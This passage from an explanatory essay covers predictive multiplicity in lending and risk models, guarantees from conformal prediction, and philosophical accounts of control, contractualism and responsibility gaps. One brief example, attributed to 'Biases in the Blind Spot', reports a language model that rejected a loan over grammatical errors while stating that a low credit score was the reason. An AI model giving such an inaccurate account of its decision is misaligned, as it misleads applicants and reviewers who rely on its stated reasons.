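A model has these same totals if it approves five of the six people who would repay and one of the four who would default, which is possible in 6 × 4 = 24 ways. The totals therefore rule out most of the 210 ways to approve six people out of ten. But each applicant gets a loan under some of the remaining 24 and is refused under others.

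### How many people depend on the choice of model

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced two measures of this problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Let h₀ be the baseline model that the lender would normally use, and R(h₀) the share of people it misclassifies. The competing models are all those of the same type with an error rate of at most R(h₀) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point.

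Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender replaced the baseline with one competing model:

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is the data about person i, the sum covers all n people, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. For ambiguity, the competing model can differ from person to person, while for discrepancy it must be the same for everybody.

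If A and B are the only models available, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 40 per cent. If the lender can choose from all 24 models, ambiguity rises to 100 per cent, but discrepancy stays at 40 per cent because no single switch changes more than four results.

Marx and colleagues also proved that discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. When two models make different yes-or-no predictions about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Models A and B reach this limit because they are never wrong about the same person.

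Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight sets of American criminal justice records, mostly about whether people were arrested again. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. In the set from COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent, well below the theoretical limit of about 66 per cent.

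These results are from 2019 and cover only simple linear models, but they still suggest that a lender trying out a few alternatives could greatly underestimate how many applicants' results depend on which model it chooses. Fitting 1,100 models to the COMPAS data in a conventional way, instead of searching for models that conflicted, produced an ambiguity of only 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent.

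The choice of model affects predictions for some groups more than others. For predictions of violent reoffending, ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which examined risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, found a different pattern for the risk of rearrest: 39 per cent for African Americans, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people.

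### Training the same kind of model again

Predictions can also change when an operator trains the same kind of model on slightly different data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were split on whether another would.

The researchers measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models make one prediction and B₁ make the other,

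self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly split. In a further experiment with 101 models of a more flexible kind, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that for each of them at least 19 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin toss.

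Self-consistency was almost the same across racial groups in this experiment. This is compatible with the large racial difference that Marx and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Marx and colleagues counted a person if any sufficiently accurate model contradicted the baseline, however unlikely ordinary training was to produce that model. Cooper and colleagues measured how often models from ordinary training disagreed. The large difference also concerned violent reoffending specifically.

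More recent evidence suggests that the problem can be much smaller. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The models gave very different weights to the prisoners' characteristics, but two picked at random had a 91 per cent chance of agreeing about a person released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. Most of the people they disagreed about were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

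Singh and Castillo explain that their models largely made the same mistakes. They also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score, which may have excluded some models that would have disagreed more. Because they were searching for fair models rather than conflicting ones, their 78 models may understate the possible disagreement, as the 1,100 conventional models did for COMPAS.

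More accurate models can disagree on fewer cases, as the formula for the limit implies. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 medical models, found fewer conflicting predictions when a more powerful type of model improved accuracy.

### The same complaint in different words

A single language model can also treat identical cases differently because of how people describe them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this with complaints about American financial companies. Priest had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrite each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social status, and instructed them to preserve every fact. The same two models and a third, Jev, then decided whether each version deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

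Complaints in styles that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better, but in 1,000 complaints that Priest had kept for the final test, these differences in the rate of monetary remedies were at most 0.5 percentage points. Two versions of the same complaint still received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time.

These percentages sound low partly because few complaints lead to money. Suppose 9 per cent of versions win money, and two versions of the same complaint get different decisions 5 per cent of the time. If Ana's version wins money, there is a 28 per cent chance that another version of her complaint would not have.

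The rewriting may have changed some facts. Two other language models flagged 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of the rewrites as containing a change that could affect the remedy, but decisions also varied among rewrites that neither flagged. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style, so the variation did not arise because they were generally insensitive to facts.

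Priest then converted every complaint into one standard style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between education levels by 94 per cent and the gap between social classes by 87 per cent. It did not make individual decisions more stable. An operator could therefore use this conversion to make groups' average results more equal and still give Ana a different answer if she had worded her complaint differently. The effect on groups also varied by system, and the same conversion reversed two of Jev's gaps.

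Retraining a language model can also change its answers, but training many models to compare their answers takes a lot of computation. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) proposes a measure that needs only one trained model. It estimates how stable a prediction is by sampling points in the model's internal representation of the data.

### Guarantees for a population and for one person

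Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can guarantee how often a lender's predictions will be wrong across a population. Suppose the lender wants to predict a range for each applicant's income next year, and wants 95 per cent of the ranges to contain the actual income. It tests its model on 99 past applicants whose records it did not use to build the model, and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is $8,000, the range for a new applicant is the model's prediction plus or minus $8,000.

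If the new applicant comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case her income is within the range. This probability holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, compare this guarantee with one that an individual might want. Let X be the data about a new applicant, Y her actual income, C(X) the range and α the permitted error rate, here 5 per cent. The population guarantee is

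P{Y ∈ C(X)} ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data.

In words, whatever the population is like, the range is right at least 95 per cent of the time on average over all applicants. The individual guarantee is

P{Y ∈ C(X) | X = x} ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data and almost every x.

The range is right at least 95 per cent of the time for people with exactly Ana's data, and for people with almost any other data an applicant could have.

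The first guarantee can hold even when the second fails badly. Suppose 4 per cent of applicants are under 25. If the range is always wrong for them and right for 99 per cent of everyone else, it is right for 0.96 × 99, or just over 95, per cent of all applicants.

Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can provide the individual guarantee without further assumptions if the data can vary continuously, as exact incomes and debts do. The ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average, because the lender's records probably contain nobody with exactly Ana's data and, without assumptions, people with exactly her data could be completely different from people with almost the same data.

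One compromise is to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of the population. A lender could do this by being right 99.5 per cent of the time overall, because even if every error fell on a single group of that size, the error rate within the group would be 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 per cent. But the lender's predicted ranges would usually have to be much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this simple approach. To protect every group of one in 1,000 people in the same way, the lender would need to be right 99.995 per cent of the time.

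The lender can do better if it chooses the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and has enough data about them. Ana then knows how often the ranges are right for people who resemble her in the ways the lender chose, but not for people with exactly her data. The lender can also make assumptions, for example that people with similar data have similar outcomes. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several later attempts to get closer to an individual guarantee in ways like these.

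These results limit what a lender can promise, but they do not show that its prediction about Ana is wrong. Barber and colleagues' results concern numerical outcomes such as income, so they do not apply directly to a prediction of whether someone will repay.

A lender can check whether several good models agree about an applicant. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends this kind of check for assessing individual predictions under the European Union's AI law. Agreement is useful evidence that a prediction is correct, but not proof, because the models can all make the same mistake.

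### Bad luck or an opportunity?

Critics object that a decision is hard to justify if it depends on which of several equally defensible models an organisation uses, and that the individual bears the consequences. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe this criticism as growing. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares the developer's choice to a coin flip and considers the problem especially serious in law and medicine, where a person typically gets one decision and has no equivalent alternative.

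Disagreement between models can help borrowers who have more than one lender to choose from. Applicant 6, rejected under model A, can still get a loan from a lender that uses model B, but she cannot get one anywhere if every lender uses model A.

One reply to the critics is that any threshold separates people who are nearly identical, so a refusal that depends on which model is used may be no worse than any other borderline refusal. This is fairly convincing for RisCanvi, where most disagreements were close to the threshold, but less so for COMPAS, where half of all the people would have to count as borderline.

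Others see multiplicity as an opportunity, because an operator with many equally accurate models can choose one that discriminates less without losing accuracy. Singh and Castillo searched for such models, then gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produced. In the training data, this reduced the largest gap between groups in false alarms (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) from 30 to 14 percentage points. Among people released in 2019, the gap fell from an average of 2.5 points with their ordinary models to 0.5, so most of the apparent benefit was limited to the training data.

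Cooper and colleagues found that individual models often had very different error rates for different groups, but that most of this unfairness disappeared when they averaged many models. A model that looks unusually fair may owe this to chance in its data. Choosing a model by fairness may also leave individual results undetermined. When Marx and colleagues used equal accuracy across racial groups to choose between COMPAS models, 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best.

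### Abstaining, averaging and tossing coins

An operator can also combine models instead of choosing one. The following table shows some ways to do this with the ten applicants.

| Rule | Approved | Bad loans | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use model A | 1 to 5 and 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Approve if either model does | 1 to 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Approve only if both do | 2 to 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a coin for each disputed case | 2 to 5, and two others on average | 1 on average | 1 on average |

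If the lender approves anyone whom either model approves, nobody loses a loan because of the choice between A and B, but the number of bad loans doubles. With all 24 models, this rule would approve everybody, so the lender would remove the arbitrariness by giving up control of its totals.

The lowest-risk rule for prisoners works the same way, and Singh and Castillo defend it with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Among people released in 2019, the rule had a false alarm rate of 28 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for their ordinary models, but it missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, compared with 17 per cent. The existing RisCanvi model missed 84 per cent of reoffenders.

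The rule also had the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for people who did not) of the methods compared, including averaging and choosing a model at random. However, about 55 per cent of the cases in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29 per cent of the people released in 2019, so the models probably overestimated risk. A rule that lowered everyone's score could have helped for that reason alone.

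Averaging works best when models make different mistakes. Each applicant who would repay is approved by 20 of the 24 possible models, and each who would default is approved by six, so a majority vote would classify all ten applicants correctly. Real models share many mistakes, so averaging them helps less. A majority vote also doesn't help when the models are evenly split on a person.

Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest abstaining when self-consistency is too low. With a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 of 101 models have to agree. Almost half of the people in the COMPAS test data would fall below this minimum. In Old Adult, another well-known dataset, the models' error rate was close to 40 per cent for the people they abstained on and 8 per cent for the rest. Abstaining avoids many mistakes, but someone still has to decide those cases.

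A lender can also abstain when a single model's output is too uncertain. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes this for language models that help underwriters assess small-business loans. The lender accepts an output only if two measures of uncertainty are below fixed limits. This takes less computation than training many models, but one model can approve an applicant with low uncertainty when an equally good model would reject the same applicant with low uncertainty.

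Tossing a coin keeps the totals the same on average and gives every disputed applicant a chance of approval. If three lenders all use model A, applicant 6 is refused three times, but if each tosses its own coin, her chance of three refusals is one in eight. Singh and Castillo point out that people often dislike randomised decisions, and applicant 6 may feel no better about being refused by a coin toss than by model A.

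### Overriding a single decision

A loan officer can still approve applicant 6 by hand, whichever rule the lender uses. Each application leads to a separate decision that someone can review, whereas no team could arrange a million feeds by hand. The lender can therefore change Ana's result, but it may not have a good reason for the result she gets. Model A's 80 per cent accuracy does not justify refusing her, since model B is just as accurate and would have approved her.

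The lender can explain how model A reached its decision, perhaps by saying that Ana's debts are too high. That explanation is accurate for model A, but model B may have used the same debts and still approved her. Marx and colleagues warn that competing models can produce contradictory explanations for the same applicant. *Systemizing Multiplicity* notes that if the lender updates its model, advice that would have earned Ana a loan under the old one may no longer be enough.

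Language models can give convincing explanations that leave out what changed their decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a loan application for $3,064 from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584. A language model approved the application when it was written in flawless English, but rejected it when the same financial details were written with frequent grammatical errors. Its stated reason for the rejection was that her credit score was too low, but the score was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. This one example does not show how often such reversals happen.

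The lender may have a good reason for using model A for everyone, such as a smaller gap in error rates between groups. That reason supports the choice of model, and it would apply equally if the model had refused applicant 1 instead of applicant 6.

A human reviewer might have better reasons, based on information the model lacks. In an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested whether reviewers' decisions depend on the choice of model. Two similarly accurate models gave 73 per cent of the applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the rest of the application.

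When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes increases of up to about 1.1 points, which would be substantial because the university admitted only 5.4 per cent of applicants. The result is still good evidence that the officers did not simply follow the scores.

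The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the scores as thresholds. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score gives its staff no such chance to disagree. A loan officer who reviews the refusals but sees only the score and the data behind it may have no better basis for a decision than the models provide.

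## Whether control of the total is control

The lender and the platform can both keep certain totals close to their targets without deciding each individual result. Is that control, or does control require being able to decide what happens to Ana? A casino is a good first example because anyone can calculate its odds exactly.

### A fair wheel

Suppose a casino has a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green zero. Customers make ten million $10 bets on red a year, each on a separate spin. The casino wins $10 with probability 19/37 and loses $10 with probability 18/37, so it makes an average of 27 cents per bet. It can expect to make $2.70 million over the year, with a standard deviation of about $32,000. Its actual profit will almost always be within 4 per cent of that amount, although it has only a 51 per cent chance of winning any particular spin.

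The casino can also change its expected take. Adding a second green pocket would raise it to $5.26 million if customers kept betting as before, and removing the green pocket would lower it to zero. But nobody can choose where the ball lands on a fair wheel. An owner who installed a magnet to choose would have an override, and the wheel would no longer be fair.

Few people would deny that a casino has some control over its take, even though it can't control where the roulette ball lands. So it seems at least possible to control a total without controlling its parts. Platforms are harder cases because their users face different risks, copy one another and change their behaviour when the settings change.

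### Control as a success rate

Philosophers often appeal to control, but Shepherd (2013) found no general account of it. *The contours of control* proposes one. It describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and happens to hit a home run. Frankie could not do it again, especially if the ball came in an inch higher. On Shepherd's account, an agent's degree of control is how often the agent would succeed across a large, well-chosen set of circumstances.

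Another of his characters, Bill, throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different situations. The table compares him with the operator of the million-user service, which uses its safer setting to reduce the number of harmed users to 500 a week. The users' risks are independent.

| Bill's dart | Success rate | Operator's total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bullseye | 11% | Exactly 500 | 1.8% |
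| Within one inch | 46% | Within 10 of 500 | 36% |
| Within five inches | 82% | Within 50 of 500 | 98% |

How much control each of them has depends on how close a result must be to the target to count as a success. The operator can reliably get close to the total it wants but rarely hits it exactly.

The rate also depends on the circumstances. Shepherd calls control narrow if it is measured with everything outside the agent held constant, and wide if outside conditions vary. An amateur darts player may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well in most places. In the earlier example of a harmful video that spreads one week in a hundred, an operator that wants fewer than 300 harmed users succeeds in about 99 per cent of all weeks, but never in a week when such a video spreads. Meta's statement that "real world events" raised its rate of violent content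 suggests that its wide control over that rate is weaker than its narrow control.

Competing motives can reduce control too. Jim and his wife Kim both want to lose weight and both love strong beer, but only Kim resists it. Shepherd calls success despite such motives hot control. If we again treat a company's decisions as its acts, a platform may have excellent cold control over a harm rate but much less hot control, because the changes that would lower the rate also reduce viewing. Facebook faced this conflict over its boost for posts likely to be reshared.

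An operator can succeed often without having control. One that aims to keep Ana safe succeeds in almost every week, but nearly all of those weeks would have been safe under the old setting too. Shepherd counts a success only if the agent's intention helps to cause it in the way that normally produces such successes. This also rules out the success of a casino that reaches its yearly target only because one visitor loses a fortune.

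### Aim, reliability and explanation

Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* treats control, like intention, as relative to a description. To control a movement under a description, an agent must meet three conditions.

1. Aim: the agent represents the movement, under that description, as something to bring about.
2. Modal support: the success is not an accident, because the movement would still have matched the aim if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
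3. Explanation: the agent's aim helps to explain this non-accidental success, either through the agent's own mind and body or through something outside that the agent uses as a means.

Kelley writes about the movements of individuals, so applying the conditions to totals extends the theory. The casino meets all three. It aims at a certain take and would get close to it even with different customers or a different croupier. If it had aimed at twice as much, it could have added a green pocket. The wheel is outside any mind the casino may have, but the casino uses it as a means.

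The third condition is the hardest for real operators. Kelley imagines someone who feels their stomach gurgling and forms the aim of digesting. Digestion is very reliable and the person wants it to happen, but they don't control it because their aim doesn't explain it. Similarly, a company that announces a target for a harm rate that was already falling for other reasons could meet the target every quarter without controlling the rate. Randomised tests are therefore very important to an operator's claim of control, because a run of good results can't establish whether the operator's aim explains them.

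The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because Kelley also counts as an aim any side effect that an agent foresees but does not intend. If a commander bombs an ammunition plant expecting civilian deaths, causing those deaths is something the commander does under that description. In this sense, an operator that keeps a setting knowing that about 500 people will be harmed each week has an aim that covers the 500. It has no such aim about Ana unless it foresees that she will be one of them.

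### Effective, fine and extensive control

Kearns's *Control* gives a more compact definition, on which an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's attitudes, such as wanting or intending it, make it probable, as long as they also cause it in the right way. A tightrope walker controls his crossing because his intention to cross both causes the crossing and makes it likely. Unlike Brown's formula for ability, this definition excludes inevitable results, such as a total viewing time of zero or more, because wanting them isn't what causes them.

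Kearns also distinguishes three ways an agent can have more or less control over an object. Effectiveness is how reliably the agent produces the intended result, fineness is how small the agent's adjustments can be, and extent is how many facts about the object the agent controls.

The casino's control over its take is highly effective but not very fine. Closing for one extra day would reduce the expected take by about $7,400, less than a quarter of the standard deviation, so nobody could tell from the yearly figure that the casino had closed that day. An operator's control over its totals has a similar limit, because small enough adjustments can't be distinguished from chance variation.

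These operators' control is most limited in extent. A casino controls its total take and perhaps how much it takes at each table, but not who wins or loses, or in what order. A platform with one shared ranking weight can produce only a tiny share of the possible combinations of individual results. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the platform controls its users' feeds, because the one who says it does is thinking of effectiveness and the one who denies it is thinking of extent.

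### Is it only influence?

One objection to this conclusion is that operators influence their totals but don't control them, because people decide for themselves what to watch and the ranking only makes some choices more likely.

Kelley distinguishes control from influence partly by whether the agent has an aim. Someone who bumps the steering wheel while waving at a friend influences the wheel without controlling it. Operators have aims, and on Kelley's theory an agent can control something through other people as well as through machines, if the agent uses them as means. Viewers' own choices therefore do not by themselves rule out control of the total.

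Control also depends on reliability, so the same setting can give control over a total but only influence over a person. Switching to the safer setting almost always halves the number of harmed users, but it lowers Ana's risk in a given week by only one in 2,000.

But the objection is right about many of the totals that companies report. Even if Meta's new ranking raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent, that does not show that Meta controlled the number of sessions, which would have been almost as high without the change. An operator that can move a total by a fraction of a per cent, while holidays and football matches move it by far more, controls only the difference between the total with its change and the total without it. The casino has much more control over its take, because it can double it or reduce it to nothing.

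### Can anything happen to a total?

A total is a number calculated after the events, so it may seem that nobody can control it in the way a driver controls a car. Only the individual views are real, and an operator that controls none of them has nothing left to control.

Kelley's treatment of digestion suggests that control of a whole need not consist of control of its parts, contrary to what this objection assumes. If someone eats in order to digest, that aim helps explain the digestion. The person may then control the digestion under a very general description, but not the particular contractions of the stomach. Kelley compares this to a lightning strike that explains why a house burned down without explaining each part of the burning. Similarly, a setting can explain why about 500 people came to harm instead of 1,000 without explaining why Ana was one of them.

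Kearns's definition also helps, because under it, agents control states of affairs. "Fewer than 600 users came to harm this week" is a state of affairs even if no separate event called "the total" occurred. It also has consequences of its own. A clinic that treats harmed users needs about half as many staff if half as many users are harmed, whoever they are, and the casino pays its croupiers out of a total.

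Sometimes, though, only the metric changes, as when reviewers become better at recognising violations. An operator that could change the figure only by retraining its reviewers would control the measurement but not what it measures.

### Harm happens to people

Ana could accept all this and reply that the total was never her concern. Harm falls on particular people, so controlling the total without controlling what happens to any one of them may miss everything that matters morally.

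A setting can determine a person's risk without determining the result. The casino, for example, gives every customer an 18/37 chance of winning on red. If a million users all face the same risk, an operator that halves the total also halves Ana's risk, along with everyone else's. But if a small group faces all the risk, the operator could halve the total by protecting half of that group completely and leaving Ana's risk unchanged. Controlling the total therefore means controlling each person's risk in some systems but not in others, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

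Contractualists think a policy is acceptable only if one can justify it to each person it affects, and they usually compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. They disagree about whether a lower risk is what Ana is owed or only the eventual harm counts. On the ex ante view, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, a complaint depends on the person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. On the ex post view, it depends on the harm that people eventually suffer.

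Suppose the operator has time this week either to block a video that is certain to harm Ana or to introduce the safer setting, but not both. The safer setting would prevent about 500 equally serious harms among a million other users. On the ex ante view, Ana can complain of a certain harm, while each of the others can complain only of an additional risk of one in 2,000. If we compare complaints one by one, Ana's is by far the strongest, so the operator should block the video and let about 500 other people come to harm.

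Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausibly high priority to identified people over statistical ones, who will suffer but whom nobody can yet name. Francis thinks we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people instead of certain harm to a few. For example, an operator might have to choose between catching the rare video that reaches 50,000 people and helping a handful of users it knows to be in danger.

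The ex ante view also makes an operator's duties depend on what it knows. Suppose one user in a group of 1,000 is certain to come to harm, and the operator could learn who it is by running its ranking program on the users' histories. Until it does, each user has a complaint about a one-in-1,000 risk, but once it identifies Ana, she has a complaint about a certain harm. Ana's situation is the same either way, yet the operator could have kept every complaint small by not looking. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* makes the general criticism that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are.

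The ex post view has a different problem, which is that it rules out almost any large service with a small risk of serious harm. Suppose a new setting gives a million people slightly better recommendations but will certainly seriously harm one of them. On this view, that person's complaint outweighs any other individual's slight benefit, so the setting is unacceptable. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Francis also objects that ex post views fail to respect the separateness of persons.

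In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska defends some priority for identified people within an ex post view. Zameska argues that only actual people can give us the kind of reasons contractualism is about, so positions that we know an actual person occupies should take priority over positions that may turn out to be empty. Suppose exactly one person in a group of 1,000 will be harmed, while in another group of 1,000 each person has an independent one-in-1,000 risk of harm. The expected loss is one person in both groups, but there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in the second will be harmed. On this view, we may treat the two cases differently.

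This may help statistical victims in very large systems more than it first appears to. Among a million users, an actual person will almost certainly be harmed, even though we cannot say who.

The ex ante view is also harder to apply to real services. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Frick treats mass vaccination as a set of individual gambles with the same risk for everyone, but many routine activities do not divide into such equal gambles. A feed is probably one such activity, because a small group may face most of the danger. To justify its setting to each user, an operator would then have to know how the risk was distributed.

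Ana's objection therefore succeeds against an operator that controls a total without knowing whose risk it is changing. It is much weaker against an operator that also measures and limits the risk to each group of users, even if neither operator could tell Ana what will happen to her.

### What meaningful human control requires

Similar questions arise about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agree that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they disagree about what this requires. Some critics of the weapons think a person has to control each outcome by deciding on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think control of the policy can be enough, if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon.

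Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take a position between these two. They build on guidance control and propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They discuss a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. The program got good results on those photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a weapon might have a low average rate of civilian deaths even if it would act the same whether or not a child was at the target. It would fail the tracking condition, since they hold that efficiency is not enough, even in achieving worthy broad goals.

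Tracking requires reasonable rather than perfect reliability, but a good total is not enough. A setting that removed half of all harmful views at random would halve the number of harmed users, but it would not respond to the fact that certain videos make Ana ill. A setting that took account of any user's warning that certain videos make them ill would respond to that fact, without anyone at the company having to decide about Ana.

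Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this requirement to every action of the system, but the person need not have foreseen the particular action. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. A platform could fail in the same way if its engineers knew what a harm rate leaves out but the executives who accepted responsibility for the rate did not.

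They also point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result and cannot blame the coin. A lender that tosses coins for disputed applicants is in this position. It does not control which of them gets a loan, but it chose to leave that to chance.

### The lift that left someone waiting

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, requires more than this. He imagines lifts in an office tower that learn from traffic to minimise waiting times. One day, they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. He uses the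 term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

He also considers whether statistical control could close the gap. In a footnote, he gives the example that 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance. He replies that this does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is therefore asking for control of each outcome, which an operator that controls only a total does not have.

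This standard seems too strict, as another of Matthias's examples shows. A program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist is designed to avoid missing a cancer, even if that means more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer was right to make this trade and is not responsible for the errors that result. But the programmer did control the balance between the two kinds of error, and could judge whether 50 false alarms for each cancer found would be too many, even without knowing which patients would get one.

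The lift manufacturer can also be held responsible for its policy. It chose to minimise the overall waiting time, and it could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than ten minutes, even if the average rose slightly. If such a rule was feasible, the executive's complaint is about the policy that left it out. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter, but it may be the most important one for the person on the 34th floor.

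Some responsibility gap remains, because no policy can prevent every bad result and nobody may be at fault for the ones that still occur. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create responsibility gaps, and that such gaps are not necessarily a problem when they do exist. Matthias himself describes a case in which a remotely operated Mars vehicle is lost in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

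### Who has the control the operator lacks?

Sometimes no one controls an outcome. In roulette, the casino does not control where the ball lands, and neither do the customers, the croupier or the wheel. Matthias writes that designers of learning machines gradually transfer control to the machine, and part of it to the environment in which the machine learns, which makes control sound like something that someone must always have. When an operator lacks control over what happens to Ana, we have to look separately at who, if anyone, has it.

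Ana may have some control herself. She can type instructions into "Your Algo", follow different accounts or put her phone away. If her instructions reliably change her feed in the way she wants, she controls it to that extent, and the operator does not know what she will see partly because she is free to change it. Others may have some control too. Political parties that adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking could get more attention, although they could not choose which voters would see the posts.

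Often nobody controls the individual result. When scattered harmful videos reach a few hundred users out of a million, which users see them is a matter of chance. Nobody chose model A with applicant 6 in mind, though the lender could still override the model's refusal of that applicant. With the ten air conditioners, whose machine runs can depend on a starting value in the controller's memory.

Kelley is unsure whether a heating system has aims at all, and whether any aims it has belong to the system or to the person who built it. We can leave that open and still judge whether the ranking program controls what Ana sees, by asking which results it would restore if something disturbed them. If the clock repair video disappeared, the program would show Ana something else she was likely to watch, whether or not it taught her to repair a clock. The program therefore keeps "a video that Ana will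 probably watch" steady, which is more specific than anything the operator decides and less specific than the video she sees.

Even this does not necessarily mean that the operator has lost control to the program. Engineers gave the program its objective, and as long as they can change it and the feeds change accordingly, the operator is using the program as a tool, much as the casino uses its wheel. Evidence of lost control would have to show that the program kept bringing about some result for Ana after the operator had changed the settings to prevent it.
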